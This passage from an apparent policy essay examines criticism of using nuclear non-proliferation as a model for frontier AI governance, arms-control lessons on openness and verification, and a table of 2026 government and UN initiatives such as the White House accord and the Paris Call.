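Specialists had been objecting to the nuclear comparison for years. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that AI is more of a general-purpose technology than nuclear power was, so governments that rely on the comparison will overestimate how much they can control the spread of models, and will focus too much on weapons and too little on the economy. This is a good argument against restricting AI in general, but a weaker one against a rule for a few models that are unusually good at breaking into banks' computer systems.

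In late September, Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. The title refers to the American programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A government persuaded that AI resembles nuclear weapons may want a treaty, or it may want to develop the technology before its rivals do.

A fuller criticism appeared on 18 November in Eurasia, an Italian geopolitics journal. Rinaldi (2026), in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*, starts from Pritzker's remark, not Lagarde's. The article reads like a translation from English. It is mostly about what the United States should do, and one sentence appears twice in slightly different Italian, perhaps because software translated both the text and a highlighted quotation from it. No reply or English original has turned up.

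Rinaldi objects that non-proliferation never freed the world from the prospect of nuclear war, not that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. It left some countries with the bomb, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan acquired it anyway. The agreements that reduced the superpowers' arsenals have since collapsed or expired. He adds that China has tripled its arsenal this decade, which fits the Pentagon's estimates, though SIPRI's figures show that it has roughly doubled. A similar system for AI would determine who may build the most powerful models, but not whether anyone should build them.

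Rinaldi also doubts that diplomacy did much to stop the bomb's spread. He quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, that Israeli air raids ended Iraq's and Syria's, and that Libya gave in to the United States and Britain. He concludes that non-proliferation is a poor template unless Washington is willing to go to war to keep other countries from getting frontier AI.

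Rinaldi's conclusion is too sweeping, but it points to a real problem. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, yet ten years later inspectors found a much larger secret programme. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, without being bombed. The United States has comparable leverage over countries that need its AI chips, but much less over China, the country that matters most.

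The strength of Rinaldi's main objection depends on where the danger comes from. Keeping other companies out does very little to stop a leading company from losing control of its own system, because that company is already a permitted holder. It does, however, leave criminals fewer places to steal or buy hacking tools. Lagarde has raised both dangers, but her financial argument in Venice was closer to the second, where Rinaldi's criticism is weaker.

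### Openness instead

Rinaldi argues that the nuclear powers could remove some of the uncertainty about who is building AI, what it can do and when it puts people at risk. He cites the United States' practice of declassifying the size of its nuclear arsenal and encouraging other countries to do the same. Panda told him that other countries notice what the United States does with nuclear weapons and often copy it.

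Rinaldi would begin with the government's own use of AI. Before deploying a powerful and risky system, the government could publish the risks it had tested for, the conditions in which it considered the system reliable, the system's known limits, and the findings that would have stopped deployment. Outsiders could then compare the government's conduct with its stated rules.

The nuclear record only partly supports the hope that others would follow. An American example can influence an ally, at least for a while, but there is little evidence that it influences a rival. In May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 warheads, and within weeks Britain disclosed that its stockpile would not exceed 225. In 2021 Britain raised that ceiling and stopped publishing the number of warheads it had ready for use. The United States has also withheld its figure in some years since 2010. Russia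 and China have never published comparable totals.

AI companies may be easier to persuade. OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies had commercial reasons to keep these scores secret. This is a small example, and each company chose what to reveal.

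Openness is also less of an alternative to the nuclear system than Rinaldi suggests, because safeguards are a form of compulsory openness, though the five recognised nuclear powers owe much less of it than other countries. Rinaldi would ask the holders of the most powerful AI to be open first, which reverses the NPT's arrangement and would be easier for everyone else to accept. This proposal is also close to what Lagarde proposed in Bologna, so the criticism applies much more to the non-proliferation treaty that reporters described than to her own code of conduct.

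However, a declaration is of little use if nobody can check it, and several writers on arms control addressed this problem. Daley (2026) began the three warnings for AI in *Proving the Negative* with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the remaining dispute was over the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. They never agreed. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, but did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement may likewise end up covering what outsiders can observe, such as very large data centres and published models, and leave what is harder to observe unregulated.

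One lesson of *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 paper by Panda and a co-author, is to avoid planning for the worst case. American negotiators in the 1980s came to a similar view about a missile treaty. They expected to catch any violation large enough to matter, and to catch it in time to respond, but they did not expect to catch every smaller one. By that standard, a few thousand hidden AI chips need not ruin an agreement unless they are enough to train something dangerous.

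Panda also recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Early technical work has helped before. In 1976 a group of scientists began working in Geneva on how to detect underground nuclear tests from their tremors, and much of the design for a monitoring network was ready when governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s. But that took twenty years, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

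Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, were more confident. They argued that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, thought governing AI at home was harder and more urgent, and should come before international frameworks. A government that cannot inspect its own developers has little to offer a foreign inspector, but banks can't wait for every country to govern AI at home, since one permissive jurisdiction is enough for a dangerous model to go online.

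### What governments did next

Governments and the UN repeatedly discussed AI between June and December, but nothing they agreed to restricts who may build or hold a frontier model.

| Step in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | Does it include inspection? | Does it limit spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meloni's calls for global rules, June and September | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July | No | No | No |
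| White House accord, 29 September | No, it is voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | No known limit |
| G7 plan to simulate AI attacks, October | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | No | "Independent oversight", not yet defined | Not specified |

There is no sign that any of these steps came from Lagarde's speech, and the dates make it unlikely for the first two. Euronews' *Meloni su intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had asked for global rules at the G7 before Anthropic's warning in September. If that means the June summit in France, she spoke within days of Lagarde. Meloni had already taken up the subject in 2024, when she chaired the G7 and invited Pope Francis to speak about AI.

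In August 2025, ten months before the Venice speech, the UN General Assembly decided to hold the Geneva dialogue. The dialogue lets governments, companies and others discuss AI, and ends with a summary by the co-chairs. A separate scientific panel supplies evidence but may not prescribe policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, so the dialogue cannot negotiate arms control.

Pritzker dismissed the White House accord with AI companies as half-hearted. The accord has since gained some deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and face minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could find failings that a company had missed or ignored. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and no foreign government is involved.

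The G7's plan is the closest to Lagarde's financial concerns. In October, *Stress test, così il G7 mette alla prova l'AI* (Santucci, 2026) reported that the group wanted to simulate AI attacks on its members' economic systems to see how ready they were. Such an exercise could test how authorities in several countries cope when many institutions fail together, which the ECB's 2024 stress test did not. The idea probably owes more to the G7's own work than to Lagarde's call. Its financial authorities had run a joint cyber exercise in April 2024, and its leaders had asked for more work on AI's risks in June.

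Lagarde evidently thought the main gap remained. On 5 November, she again expressed hope for an international framework and said that the AI companies themselves were asking public authorities to "protect us from ourselves", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

Four days later, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, much as Lamy had suggested eleven days earlier. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. They may still join later, as the United States did with the Paris Call on cybersecurity, three years after France launched it in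 2018.

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, was also dissatisfied. On 18 November, nine days after Canada signed, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). Carney has run the central banks of Canada and England and chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years. His background is therefore closer to Lagarde's than that of any other head of government, and unlike her, he could open treaty talks.

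UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the most ambitious timetable when he called on countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had been open to an AI agency modelled on the IAEA since June 2023, three years before Lagarde spoke in Venice. He acknowledged then that only member states could create one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.
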